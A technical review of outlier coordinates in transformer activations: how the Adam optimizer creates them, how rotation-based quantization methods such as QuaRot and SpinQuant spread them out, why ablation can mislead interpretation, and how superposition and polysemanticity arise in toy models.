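A 2024 study tested this by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with either Adam or SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, so that a Gaussian scores 0) rose past 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 throughout training under SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, but it reached the same loss, so undertraining does not explain the difference. *S2D* (2026) cites this result in arguing that extreme magnitudes are mostly artifacts of optimization.

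Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a similar comparison with 130-million-parameter models based on GPT-2. They also introduced OrthoAdam, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step and rotates the step back. OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, but they are rotated away from the native ones. Many of their models also used a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. The standard version makes the weights add to 1, so an attention head with nothing relevant to attend to tends to put its attention on the first token. The modified version lets a head attend to almost nothing.

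| Optimizer | Gains in normalisation | Softmax | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Standard | 26.9 | 263.7 |
| Adam | Single | Modified | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | Single | Modified | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | Modified | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | Single | Modified | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Modified | 26.8 | 3.0 |
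| OrthoAdam | Single | Standard | 27.3 | 323.0 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (RMSNorm) | Modified | 26.7 | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Modified | 26.6 | 188.4 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others. With a single gain and the modified softmax, replacing Adam with OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3 and left perplexity almost unchanged. OrthoAdam differs from Adam only in its choice of axes, so this is strong evidence that the choice matters.

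The last three rows show that changing the optimizer does not always eliminate the outliers. Giving each coordinate its own gain brought them back, which makes sense because this treats coordinates individually. Elhage and colleagues had removed those gains and kept Adam, and the outliers persisted. Apparently, either Adam or the gains can sustain the outliers without the other.

The symmetry argument does not explain why restoring the standard softmax brings back outliers on native axes, because softmax compares token positions, not coordinates. In longer runs with the standard softmax, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 on the first token. In a model based on Llama 2, OrthoAdam barely changed kurtosis on the first or later tokens unless the softmax was changed too. Kaul and colleagues describe the dominance of the first token and the outliers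 as unrelated, but these results suggest some interaction.

### Why a rotated residual stream trains just as well

In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) asked whether Adam benefits from the axes in which a network stores its weights. They rotated each gradient, computed Adam's step from the rotated gradient, and rotated the step back. When the rotation mixed weights from across the whole network, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained 16 percent more slowly, and a small vision transformer trained 96 percent more slowly. SGD performed the same with and without the rotation.

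This seems to conflict with Elhage and colleagues' finding that models with a rotated residual stream train as well as the baseline, but the two experiments mix different weights. Rotating the stream replaces W_in with W_in Rᵀ, which mixes only weights that lead into the same MLP neuron. Maes and colleagues call this an output-wise rotation, and it caused no significant slowdown in any of their three architectures. Rotating the stream also replaces W_out with R W_out, which mixes weights that lead out of the same neuron. This input-wise rotation slowed training, but by less than mixing all the weights in a layer.

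In the embedding matrix, mixing weights that belong to different tokens hurt more than the same mixing did in any other type of layer, perhaps because some tokens are much more common than others. Mixing weights only within each token's vector, as a rotation of the residual stream does, had no noticeable effect.

The match isn't perfect, because rotating the attention value matrices slowed training even when the rotation was output-wise. We might therefore expect rotating the residual stream to slow training slightly too. Elhage and colleagues saw slight differences between their models early in training, but these disappeared within about a billion tokens. Adam seems to benefit from treating different tokens and neurons separately, but hardly at all from treating residual coordinates separately, so the outlier coordinates look like a side effect of a method that is useful for other reasons.

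### Training recipes that remove outliers

An optimizer can derive its axes from the gradients instead of using a random rotation. These axes rotate with the gradients, so the native axes lose their advantage. *ARO* shows that simplified versions of SOAP, SPlus and Muon all rotate the gradient, rescale it and rotate it back. Maes and colleagues found that GPT-2 also learned faster when Adam used axes taken from the gradient's singular vectors instead of the native axes.

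*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compared SOAP with AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP reduced average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity. (The paper's version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so a Gaussian's 3 is not the reference point.) Lower learning rates also reduced outliers, as did a larger ε, which makes Adam's rescaling less uneven when gradients are small. But in a 7-billion-parameter model, raising ε enough to suppress the outliers slowed learning considerably.

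He et al. also suppressed outliers while keeping AdamW, by removing the normalisation layers and adding other measures to keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, peak kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with over 600 in the standard design, and the loss was about the same. They concluded that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and Adam's separate rescaling of each weight.

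*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of a recipe with a different optimizer. The recipe uses Muon, which factors the gradient matrix as G = UΣVᵀ and steps along UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient to RG therefore rotates the step to RUVᵀ. Yet in models with 1.4 billion parameters, changing from Adam to Muon only lowered excess kurtosis from 1,819 to 1,575.

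One reason is that Park and colleagues still trained the embeddings with Adam, which was faster. Using Muon for the embeddings too reduced excess kurtosis to 361. They then went back to Adam for the embeddings and tried two architectural changes, a single gain in each normalisation layer and a learned matrix that spreads large embedding values over many coordinates. Either change alone left excess kurtosis at 67 or more, but the two together reduced it to 0.04. The full recipe kept excess kurtosis low over a trillion tokens and made training only about 2 percent slower than with Adam. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) rightly cautions against crediting the optimizer with the effect of the whole recipe.

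Other comparisons also favour Muon, but by smaller margins. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found that Muon produced the lowest ratio of largest to median activation among the optimizers tested, and that higher learning rates raised this ratio for every optimizer. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found slightly lower activation kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks.

Weight decay can also limit outliers. When McClendon and colleagues varied the decay coefficient λ, the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ would roughly halve the peak.

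*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that extreme magnitudes are useful to the network, whereas *S2D* treats them as preventable artifacts. Normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others, and a network can use this to control their scale. When the researchers added a learned gate that could rescale them instead, activations stayed small throughout training.

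The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate an outlier's size from its position. A need for rescaling could explain why a network develops a very large feature, but not why that feature lies along a native axis. Adam's step gives a reason for the alignment. The successful recipes don't show that networks can do without rescaling, because Kaul and colleagues changed the softmax and Park and colleagues changed the normalisation, and either change may have given the network another way to rescale.

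## Outlier coordinates and quantization

Outlier coordinates make quantization harder. Quantization stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so most numbers have to be rounded. Each coordinate is rounded separately, so the size of the error depends on the choice of axes.

### How one large value spoils the rounding

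Absmax quantization, a very common scheme, spaces the allowed values evenly and fits them to the largest number in the vector. With N bits, the step between neighbouring values is

Δ = max|x_i| / (2^(N−1) − 1)

For 8 bits, the divisor is 127. Suppose a residual vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 60 and the rest typically about 1 in size. The step is 60/127, or about 0.47, so an ordinary coordinate can only become 0, ±0.47, ±0.94 and so on. A value of 0.2 becomes 0. With 4 bits, the divisor is 7, the step grows to about 8.6, and nearly every ordinary coordinate rounds to zero.

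Dettmers's (2022) blog post *llm int8 and emergent features* shows the same effect with nine numbers between −2.11 and 0.34. 8-bit rounding introduces one error, in the second decimal place. When −67 is included as a tenth number, rounding turns three of the original nine into zero and gives −0.28, −0.29, −0.38 and −0.53 the same value.

Rotating the 4,096-coordinate vector before rounding it reduces the rounding error. A suitable rotation is a Hadamard matrix scaled so that every entry is 1/64 or −1/64. The outlier then adds 60/64, or about 0.94, to some coordinates and subtracts it from the others. The ordinary values mix among themselves and keep a typical size of about 1. The largest coordinate is now around 5 and the rounding step about 0.04, less than a tenth of what it was. Rotating back afterward keeps this gain, because a rotation preserves the length of the error vector.

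The important quantity is the ratio of the largest coordinate to the root mean square, which *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) calls the crest factor. In the example, this ratio falls from about 44 to about 4.

### From special treatment to rotation

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) traced the failure of 8-bit rounding in large language models to outliers of this kind. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outlier values for each sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in six coordinates, which the paper calls "outlier features". Plain absmax rounding raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than the rounded 6.7-billion-parameter model. The paper's method keeps the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and rounds the other 99.9 percent to 8 bits, which brought perplexity back to 12.45.

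Processing a few coordinates separately is awkward for hardware built to multiply whole matrices. Giving each coordinate its own rounding step size would also preserve accuracy. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested this on OPT-66B, whose accuracy was 69.5 percent before rounding, 69.4 percent with one step size per coordinate, and 32.9 percent with one per token. But a matrix product sums over coordinates, and a step size that differs between terms can't be factored out of the sum, so fast low-precision hardware can't use this method.

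SmoothQuant therefore divides each coordinate j by a factor s_j before rounding and multiplies the matching weights by s_j, which leaves the product unchanged:

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

Here X_j holds the activations in coordinate j, W_j holds the weights that read it, and α is usually 0.5. If the activations reach 64 and the weights reach 1, then s_j is 8, and both reach 8 after scaling. This works because outliers stay in the same coordinates from token to token. However, *DFRot* (2024) points out that the scaling only moves the outliers from the activations into the weights, so it works poorly when they are very large.

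Rotation instead spreads the outliers across many coordinates. Earlier methods had rotated individual weight matrices before rounding. *QuaRot* rotates the entire residual stream with a randomised Hadamard matrix and folds the rotation into the weights. The symmetry of the stream allows this without reducing accuracy. It then rounds weights, activations and stored keys and values to 4 bits. With rounding to the nearest value, the perplexity of Llama-2 7B was 8.37, compared with 83.12 for SmoothQuant at 4 bits and 5.47 for the original model. Rounding the weights with GPTQ, which adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors, lowered QuaRot's perplexity to 6.10.

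Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, measured the kurtosis of Llama-2 7B's activations before and after a random rotation. Kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers before the rotation and was about 3 in every layer after it. By the statistical definition, the rotated model's residual stream no longer has a detectable privileged basis.

Some random rotations work better than others, however. Liu and colleagues tried 100 of them on the same model at 4 bits, and the best beat the worst by 13 points of average accuracy on reasoning tasks. For random Hadamard matrices, the gap was still 6 points. All these rotations give identical outputs before rounding, so the gaps reflect only how well each set of axes suits the rounding. SpinQuant therefore learns the rotation by gradient descent on the quantized model's loss. The resulting model had an average accuracy of 64.0, against 66.9 for the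 unquantized model.

### Whether rotation still helps in 4-bit block formats

Newer chips support formats in which each small block of coordinates has its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own block. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and restricts the scale to powers of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 with a more precise scale, plus one scale for the whole tensor. Both store each number as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 with a sign, times the scale.

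Under the standard MXFP4 rule, the block that contains the value 60 gets a scale of 8. The outlier becomes 48, the largest value available at that scale, and every value in the block with magnitude below 2 becomes zero. The other 127 blocks are unaffected. Rotating all 4,096 coordinates would spread the outlier across every block, whereas rotating only the affected block would put about 10.6 into each of its 32 coordinates and leave the other blocks unchanged.

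*MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Rotating within blocks of 32 raised average accuracy by 1.17 points under MXFP4 but lowered it by 0.45 points under NVFP4. Full rotation helped MXFP4 less and caused some of the largest losses under NVFP4. The researchers suggest that NVFP4's smaller blocks and finer scales already capture most of the local variation, so rotation has little left to fix.

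Results vary considerably around these averages. The best MXFP4 recipe for each of the six models included some rotation, but so did the best NVFP4 recipe for four of them. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) also found that rotating groups of 16 coordinates improved its own NVFP4 method. In the same experiments, rotations of 128 coordinates clearly beat rotations of 32 under MXFP4, which would not be expected if rotations simply worked better inside the block.

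Researchers also disagree about how badly full rotation works under MXFP4. Frumkin and colleagues still saw a small average gain. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) calls full rotation and MXFP4 incompatible, because rotation redistributes the outliers across blocks and MXFP4's power-of-two scales amplify the resulting error. Jokar's survey of 43 methods of transforming a model before rounding lists the poor results with full rotation as unexplained.

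Not all companies have adopted rotation. According to Jokar, the frontier mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 did not transform the weights first, and the NVFP4 releases that also round activations do not mention rotation. Some other 4-bit releases do use SpinQuant. Rotation has also spread to training. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) rotates groups of 16 coordinates before each matrix multiplication.

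Jokar notes that on an idealised floating-point grid, rotation can reduce accuracy by destroying a helpful arrangement in which large activations are multiplied by small weights. This arrangement makes the native axes good for rounding whether or not any of them tracks a property of the text, so a loss of accuracy after rotation is not evidence that the native axes carry concepts.

### Why damage from removal doesn't establish meaning

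Removing outlier coordinates can severely degrade a model's performance. *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling a few such coordinates, which involved less than 0.0001 percent of the parameters, disrupted BERT-family models. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier coordinates of a large model to zero, perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for the same number of random coordinates. These results might suggest that the outliers encode something important about the input.

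The comparison with random coordinates is uneven, though, because deleting a coordinate of size 60 changes the vector far more than deleting one of size 1. In the 4,096-coordinate example, the outlier contributes 3,600 of a total squared length of about 7,700. Deleting it makes the next normalisation step divide by a smaller number, so every other coordinate comes out 1.37 times as large. This disrupts later layers even if the outlier had the same value on every input and therefore carried no information.

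*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines massive activations, which are single values typically at least 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2 7B, these occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Across 100 sequences, the two largest averaged about 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83.

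They then changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear:

| Change to Llama-2 7B | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting a value to zero tests whether the model depends on having a number of roughly that size there, while setting it to its mean tests whether the model uses its variation across inputs. Llama-2 depends on the massive activations being present but makes no measurable use of their variation, so Sun and colleagues describe them as fixed bias terms. Someone who ran only the zeroing test could easily have assumed that coordinate 1415 represents a concept.

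*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Owen and colleagues in which suppressing massive activations was harmless in some models.

### What the outliers do

Massive activations appear to let attention heads direct unneeded attention weight to particular tokens. Sun and colleagues found that the keys of tokens with massive activations attract most of this weight, which makes these tokens attention sinks. Their value vectors then add nearly the same vector to the head's output every time. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) supports this with measurements showing that, wherever sinks occurred, their contribution pointed in almost the same direction for all tokens.

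The best causal evidence comes from training. When Sun and colleagues gave each attention head an explicit key and value to use as a bias, the models no longer developed massive activations. This fits the view that the large coordinates substituted for a missing component. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that sinks also help by keeping attention from blending the tokens' representations too much. But sinks don't always require massive activations. McClendon and colleagues describe a change to the training of value vectors that suppressed the massive activations and left the sinks in place.

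The bias account may not apply to every outlier coordinate. Sun and colleagues applied the definition from LLM.int8(), which requires a coordinate to be large on many tokens, and found 10 such coordinates in Llama-2 7B and 25 in the 13B model. None of them had massive activations, so the test with mean values did not cover these more widespread outliers. Dettmers has speculated that they help later layers suppress irrelevant features.

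Several studies connect widespread outliers to word frequency. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked those in BERT and RoBERTa to how often tokens occur in the training data. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) examined the last layer of eight larger models, where a handful of coordinates have extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Pythia-12b had 36 such coordinates out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered the model's next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When only those 36 were kept, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the".

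Five of the eight models followed this pattern. OPT-13b did not, even though its outliers were the most extreme, at 29 standard deviations above the mean. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points, so a coordinate's size is a poor guide to its importance, let alone its meaning. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the outliers' contributions cancel out when the unembedding adds them up.

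Some outlier coordinates carry information about a task. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with yes-or-no answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then tried to reproduce each model's decisions by applying a threshold to the single coordinate with the highest variance. For GPT-2 on film reviews, accuracy fell only from 91.77 to 91.69 percent. Averaged over the five tasks, the relative loss of accuracy was 2.9 percent for GPT-2, but 16 percent for BERT and 19 percent for RoBERTa.

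This is good evidence that an outlier coordinate can vary with the input in a way that matters, unlike the massive activations in Llama-2. It is weaker evidence for a special link between the task and a native axis, because fine-tuning on a yes-or-no task can separate the two answers along one strong direction, which will usually show up in many coordinates at once. Rudman and colleagues found that many single coordinates worked well and that accuracy rose with variance, although in BERT, using only the fifth-largest outlier reduced accuracy on a question-answering task by just 0.56 percent, while using only the largest reduced it by about 22 percent. They compared single coordinates with the full representation rather than with random directions, so their results don't show how much the native axes contributed.

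### Distorted cosine similarity

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether a model represents two words or sentences alike. It is a sum over coordinates:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A coordinate that is large in both vectors can dominate their cosine similarity. For example, if two vectors share the value 60 in one coordinate and their other 4,095 coordinates are unrelated and of size about 1, their cosine similarity is about 3,600/7,700, or 0.47. Without the outlier, it would be close to 0.

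Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured each coordinate's share of the average cosine between random tokens. In the next-to-last layer of XLNet, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single coordinate accounted for 99.6 percent of it. The outliers also determined which pairs of tokens looked similar. When they removed one coordinate from BERT's next-to-last layer, the new similarities explained less than 5 percent of the variance in the old ones. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones whose removal most changed the models' predictions.

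Rotating the model does not fix inflated cosine similarities, because cosine similarity is the same in every rotated basis. Rotation removes the outlier coordinate, but the dominant direction still inflates the similarities. The problem also becomes harder to notice, because no coordinate looks unusual.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the similarities closer to human judgements. Only the division depends on the basis. It does little in a rotated model, where the outlier's excess variance is spread almost evenly over all coordinates, so the standardisation should come before the rotation.

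### Saved coordinate lists after a rotation

Suppose a researcher has saved the coordinates of Llama-2 7B's two massive activations, [1415, 2533], and later loads a version of the model with a QuaRot-style rotation fused into its weights. The vectors still have 4,096 entries, so the indices are still valid, and the model behaves as before apart from rounding. But coordinate 1415 now holds a mixture of all 4,096 original coordinates. On the first token, the two massive activations together contribute (±2,557 ± 1,507)/64 to each new coordinate, a magnitude of about 64 or 16.

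A script that sets the listed coordinates to zero would run without an error but remove only about 0.05 percent of the vector's squared length, so perplexity would hardly change. The researcher could then conclude that massive activations don't matter in this model, even though the script had not removed them.

Saved directions stop working in the same way, so a steering vector v from the original model has to become Rv in the rotated one. If the rotation R is available, the dot product of column i of R with the rotated vector gives the old value of coordinate i. Without R, one can estimate it in a model with RMSNorm by finding the rotation that best maps the original embedding matrix onto the new one. The fit should be close because embeddings usually stay in higher precision.

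If the activations' kurtosis was in the hundreds for the original checkpoint and is near 3 for the new one, someone has probably rotated the residual stream. Rotations confined to small blocks do less damage to a saved list of outlier coordinates. For example, if coordinates are numbered from 0, a rotation within blocks of 32 would spread the content of coordinate 1415 only over coordinates 1408 to 1439.

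Lists of MLP neurons are more robust, because the weights cancel the rotation of the residual stream before the nonlinearity. The version of SpinQuant that fuses all its rotations into the weights does not change the neurons. QuaRot and the other version of SpinQuant add a second rotation inside the MLP block while the model runs, after the nonlinearity and just before the down-projection, the matrix W_out that writes back to the stream. Code that reads activations straight after the nonlinearity (or after the multiplication, in a gated block) therefore still finds neuron 300 at index 300. Code that reads the input to the down-projection, which is the same thing in an ordinary model, may instead get a mixture of all the neurons.

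The down-projection's weights also change to undo the second rotation, so column 300 of W_out no longer shows what neuron 300 writes to the residual stream.

| Method | Saved list of residual coordinates | Saved list of MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | Valid | Valid |
| SmoothQuant | Valid, but values after normalisation are rescaled | Valid |
| SpinQuant, fused rotations only | Invalid | Valid |
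| QuaRot, and SpinQuant with added rotations | Invalid | Valid before the added rotation, invalid after it |

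## Superposition, or more features than axes

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so some features must overlap. No rotation can undo this, whereas activations that have only been rotated can be rotated back to their original coordinates.

The overlap between two features is the dot product of their directions. Rotation changes coordinates but not dot products, so whether a layer is in superposition doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Polysemanticity does depend on the axes, because it describes how individual coordinates respond. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by the features' directions. It also requires that a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a chosen error. Without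 this requirement, a layer could count as representing features whose values can't be recovered from it.

Superposition and privileged axes are separate questions, so there are four cases:

| | Special axes | No special axes |
|---|---|---|
| **No more features than dimensions** | Features on the axes: formality along (1, 0) and tone along (0, 1) | Perpendicular features off the axes: formality along (0.71, 0.71) and tone along (−0.71, 0.71) |
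| **More features than dimensions** | Three features shared between two ReLU neurons | Five features spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane, at any orientation |

Perpendicular features can also lie off the axes in a layer with special axes, as in the network that multiplies x and y using neurons that respond to x + y and x − y.

### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers and then reconstruct it:

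h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The data was synthetic, so the features were known in advance. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column W_i of W is the direction that stores feature i, and the entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between these directions. Training minimises the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where the importance I_i weights the error in feature i.

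One experiment had five features of decreasing importance and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged in a regular pentagon.

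A network with two features and one dimension shows why sparsity and importance matter. The network can store one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in the same dimension with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) then recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂, unless both features are present and cancel out. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the other. If the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I (at most 1), the average loss is Ip from dropping the second and (1 + I)p² from sharing the dimension. Sharing is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + I). This threshold is one half when the features are equally important, and about 9 percent when the second is a tenth as important as the first.

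Sharing depends on the final ReLU. When Elhage and colleagues removed it from their model, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions. Shi and colleagues calculate that, for equally important features of this kind, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the share is 1 − p/(1 − p), or 89 percent when p is 0.1. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network stores well.

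*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) analysed a related model and found that whether features share dimensions depends on kurtosis, this time of one feature's values across inputs. If the kurtosis is above 3, features of middling importance each get a fraction of a dimension, while below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is present on 10 percent of inputs, always with the value 1, has a kurtosis of about 8.

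### How the network keeps interference small

In the pentagon, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features further away. Interference is the error that these overlaps add when the network reads a feature. The table shows the values of WᵀWx, before the bias and the ReLU, when one or two features have the value 1:

| Features present | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
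|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is present, the ReLU turns both values of −0.81 into zero, so the largest overlaps cause no error. A negative bias can remove the two values of 0.31, but it also lowers the output for feature 1, and the network compensates by lengthening its feature vectors. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the network reconstructs a feature value of 1 as 1 and outputs 0 for the feature's neighbours, but it reconstructs a value of 0.5 as only 0.28. The trained networks learned a slight negative bias, which removes less interference but distorts weak features less.

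These tricks can fail when several features are present at once. In the last row of the table, feature 2 is absent but has a stronger reading than either of the features that are present. Two or more of the five features occur together on only about 8 percent of inputs at 90 percent sparsity, but on 81 percent at 50 percent sparsity, so the pentagon would be a poor code there.

Spaces with more dimensions have room for more directions that are nearly perpendicular. If k features with random directions are present in a space of m dimensions, each with the value 1, they add an error of about √(k/m) to the reading of any other feature. With 1,024 dimensions, the error is about 0.1 for 10 features and 1 for 1,000. Features that the network stores but that are absent from the input do not add to this error.

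Replacing W with OW, for any rotation O, leaves WᵀW unchanged, so nothing in this model favours the native axes and the pentagon can sit at any angle.

### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

To study superposition with privileged axes, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They gave the network 10 features of decreasing importance and five hidden neurons, trained 1,000 networks for each sparsity level and examined the one with the lowest loss:

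| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
| 20–50% | Three features with a neuron each, and three more that share two neurons |
| 15% | Two features with a neuron each, and five more that share three neurons |
| 5–8% | Eight features, with every neuron shared |
| 4% or less | All 10 features, each as a different pair of neurons |

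The three features that share two neurons have weights along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, so the first feature activates both neurons and each of the others activates one. Both neurons are polysemantic, although other neurons in the same layer each respond to a single feature.

A ReLU in the hidden layer makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't prevent superposition. Even when features share neurons, each one still tends to be represented by a small set of neurons rather than an arbitrary direction.

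This network has little use for its hidden ReLU, since it only has to copy its input. When Elhage and colleagues gave it a hidden bias, training made all the biases positive, so the neurons behaved linearly. They therefore trained another network to compute absolute values, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle 20 of the 100 features. Each neuron served a single feature when every feature was always present, but all the neurons were highly polysemantic when each feature was present on 0.1 percent of inputs. At intermediate levels, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, while many shared neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron could look monosemantic to a researcher who examined only its strongest activations.

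### Other explanations for polysemantic neurons

These experiments show that small networks can use superposition, but a polysemantic neuron in a language model may have another cause. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also points out that dictionary learning, which searches activations for interpretable directions, can succeed without superposition, so its success doesn't prove superposition.

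Features may lie off the axes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that training often stops at a good but imperfect solution. If two features rarely occur together, mixing them in one neuron rarely causes an error, so training does little to separate them. A network may also use one neuron for two features that are correlated in its training data, even if a person would call them unrelated. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, discuss dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and so favors spreading each feature over several neurons.

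*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) describes a cause of polysemanticity that can operate even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The essay *Incidental polysemanticity* explains it with a model much like the first one above, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the sum of absolute activations. Training strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate regardless of size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature depends on the single neuron that happened to have the largest weight for it at the start.

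At initialization, two features have their largest weights on the same one of m neurons with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the neuron can represent both, for example dogs with a positive activation and aeroplanes with a negative one. The output ReLU keeps the two features distinct, so training doesn't push them onto different neurons. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, which gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256, or 4 in a network of 4,096, and the experiments roughly matched it.

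Widening the layer is therefore inefficient, because the expected number falls to one only at about 16,000 neurons. The essay suggests copying a polysemantic neuron, adding noise to each copy's incoming weights and training a little longer, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature.

One reader objected that the training data never contained two features at once. If a dog and an aeroplane appeared in the same input, the reader argued, they would cancel out, and the resulting error would push the features apart. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect of co-occurrence needed testing. The penalty on activations that drives the process is also uncommon in real training.

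Incidental polysemanticity can count as superposition under one definition but not another. The dog and aeroplane directions have an overlap of −1 and a decoder can recover both, so the pair meets both of Shi and colleagues' conditions for superposition. But the layer has more dimensions than features, so it isn't in superposition in the sense used here.

Other accounts question whether the neuron's features are really unrelated. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may share a word. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks, for example, may just detect the word "bank". *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons and proposes two further possibilities. A small network may use one neuron for a coarse concept, such as all cars,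 where a larger one has a neuron for each kind of car. A neuron's concept can also branch during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily mistake "iy" and "do it yourself" for unrelated features.

According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much off-axis features, training noise and superposition each contribute to polysemanticity in trained models.

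### Why no rotation can separate the features

A rotation preserves angles, so it can give every feature its own axis only if the features are already perpendicular, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. Stretching the space doesn't help either, because with more features than dimensions at least one feature direction is a combination of the others, and it remains one after any invertible linear map. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this as the pigeonhole principle. In its example, red, green and blue are 120 degrees apart in a plane, and two neurons are too few for each colour to have its own.

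When a space with m dimensions represents more than m concepts, any method that assigns one coordinate to each concept must leave some concepts out or put several on the same coordinate. Principal component analysis has the same limit, since it returns at most m perpendicular directions. Dictionary learning avoids this limit by using more than m units.

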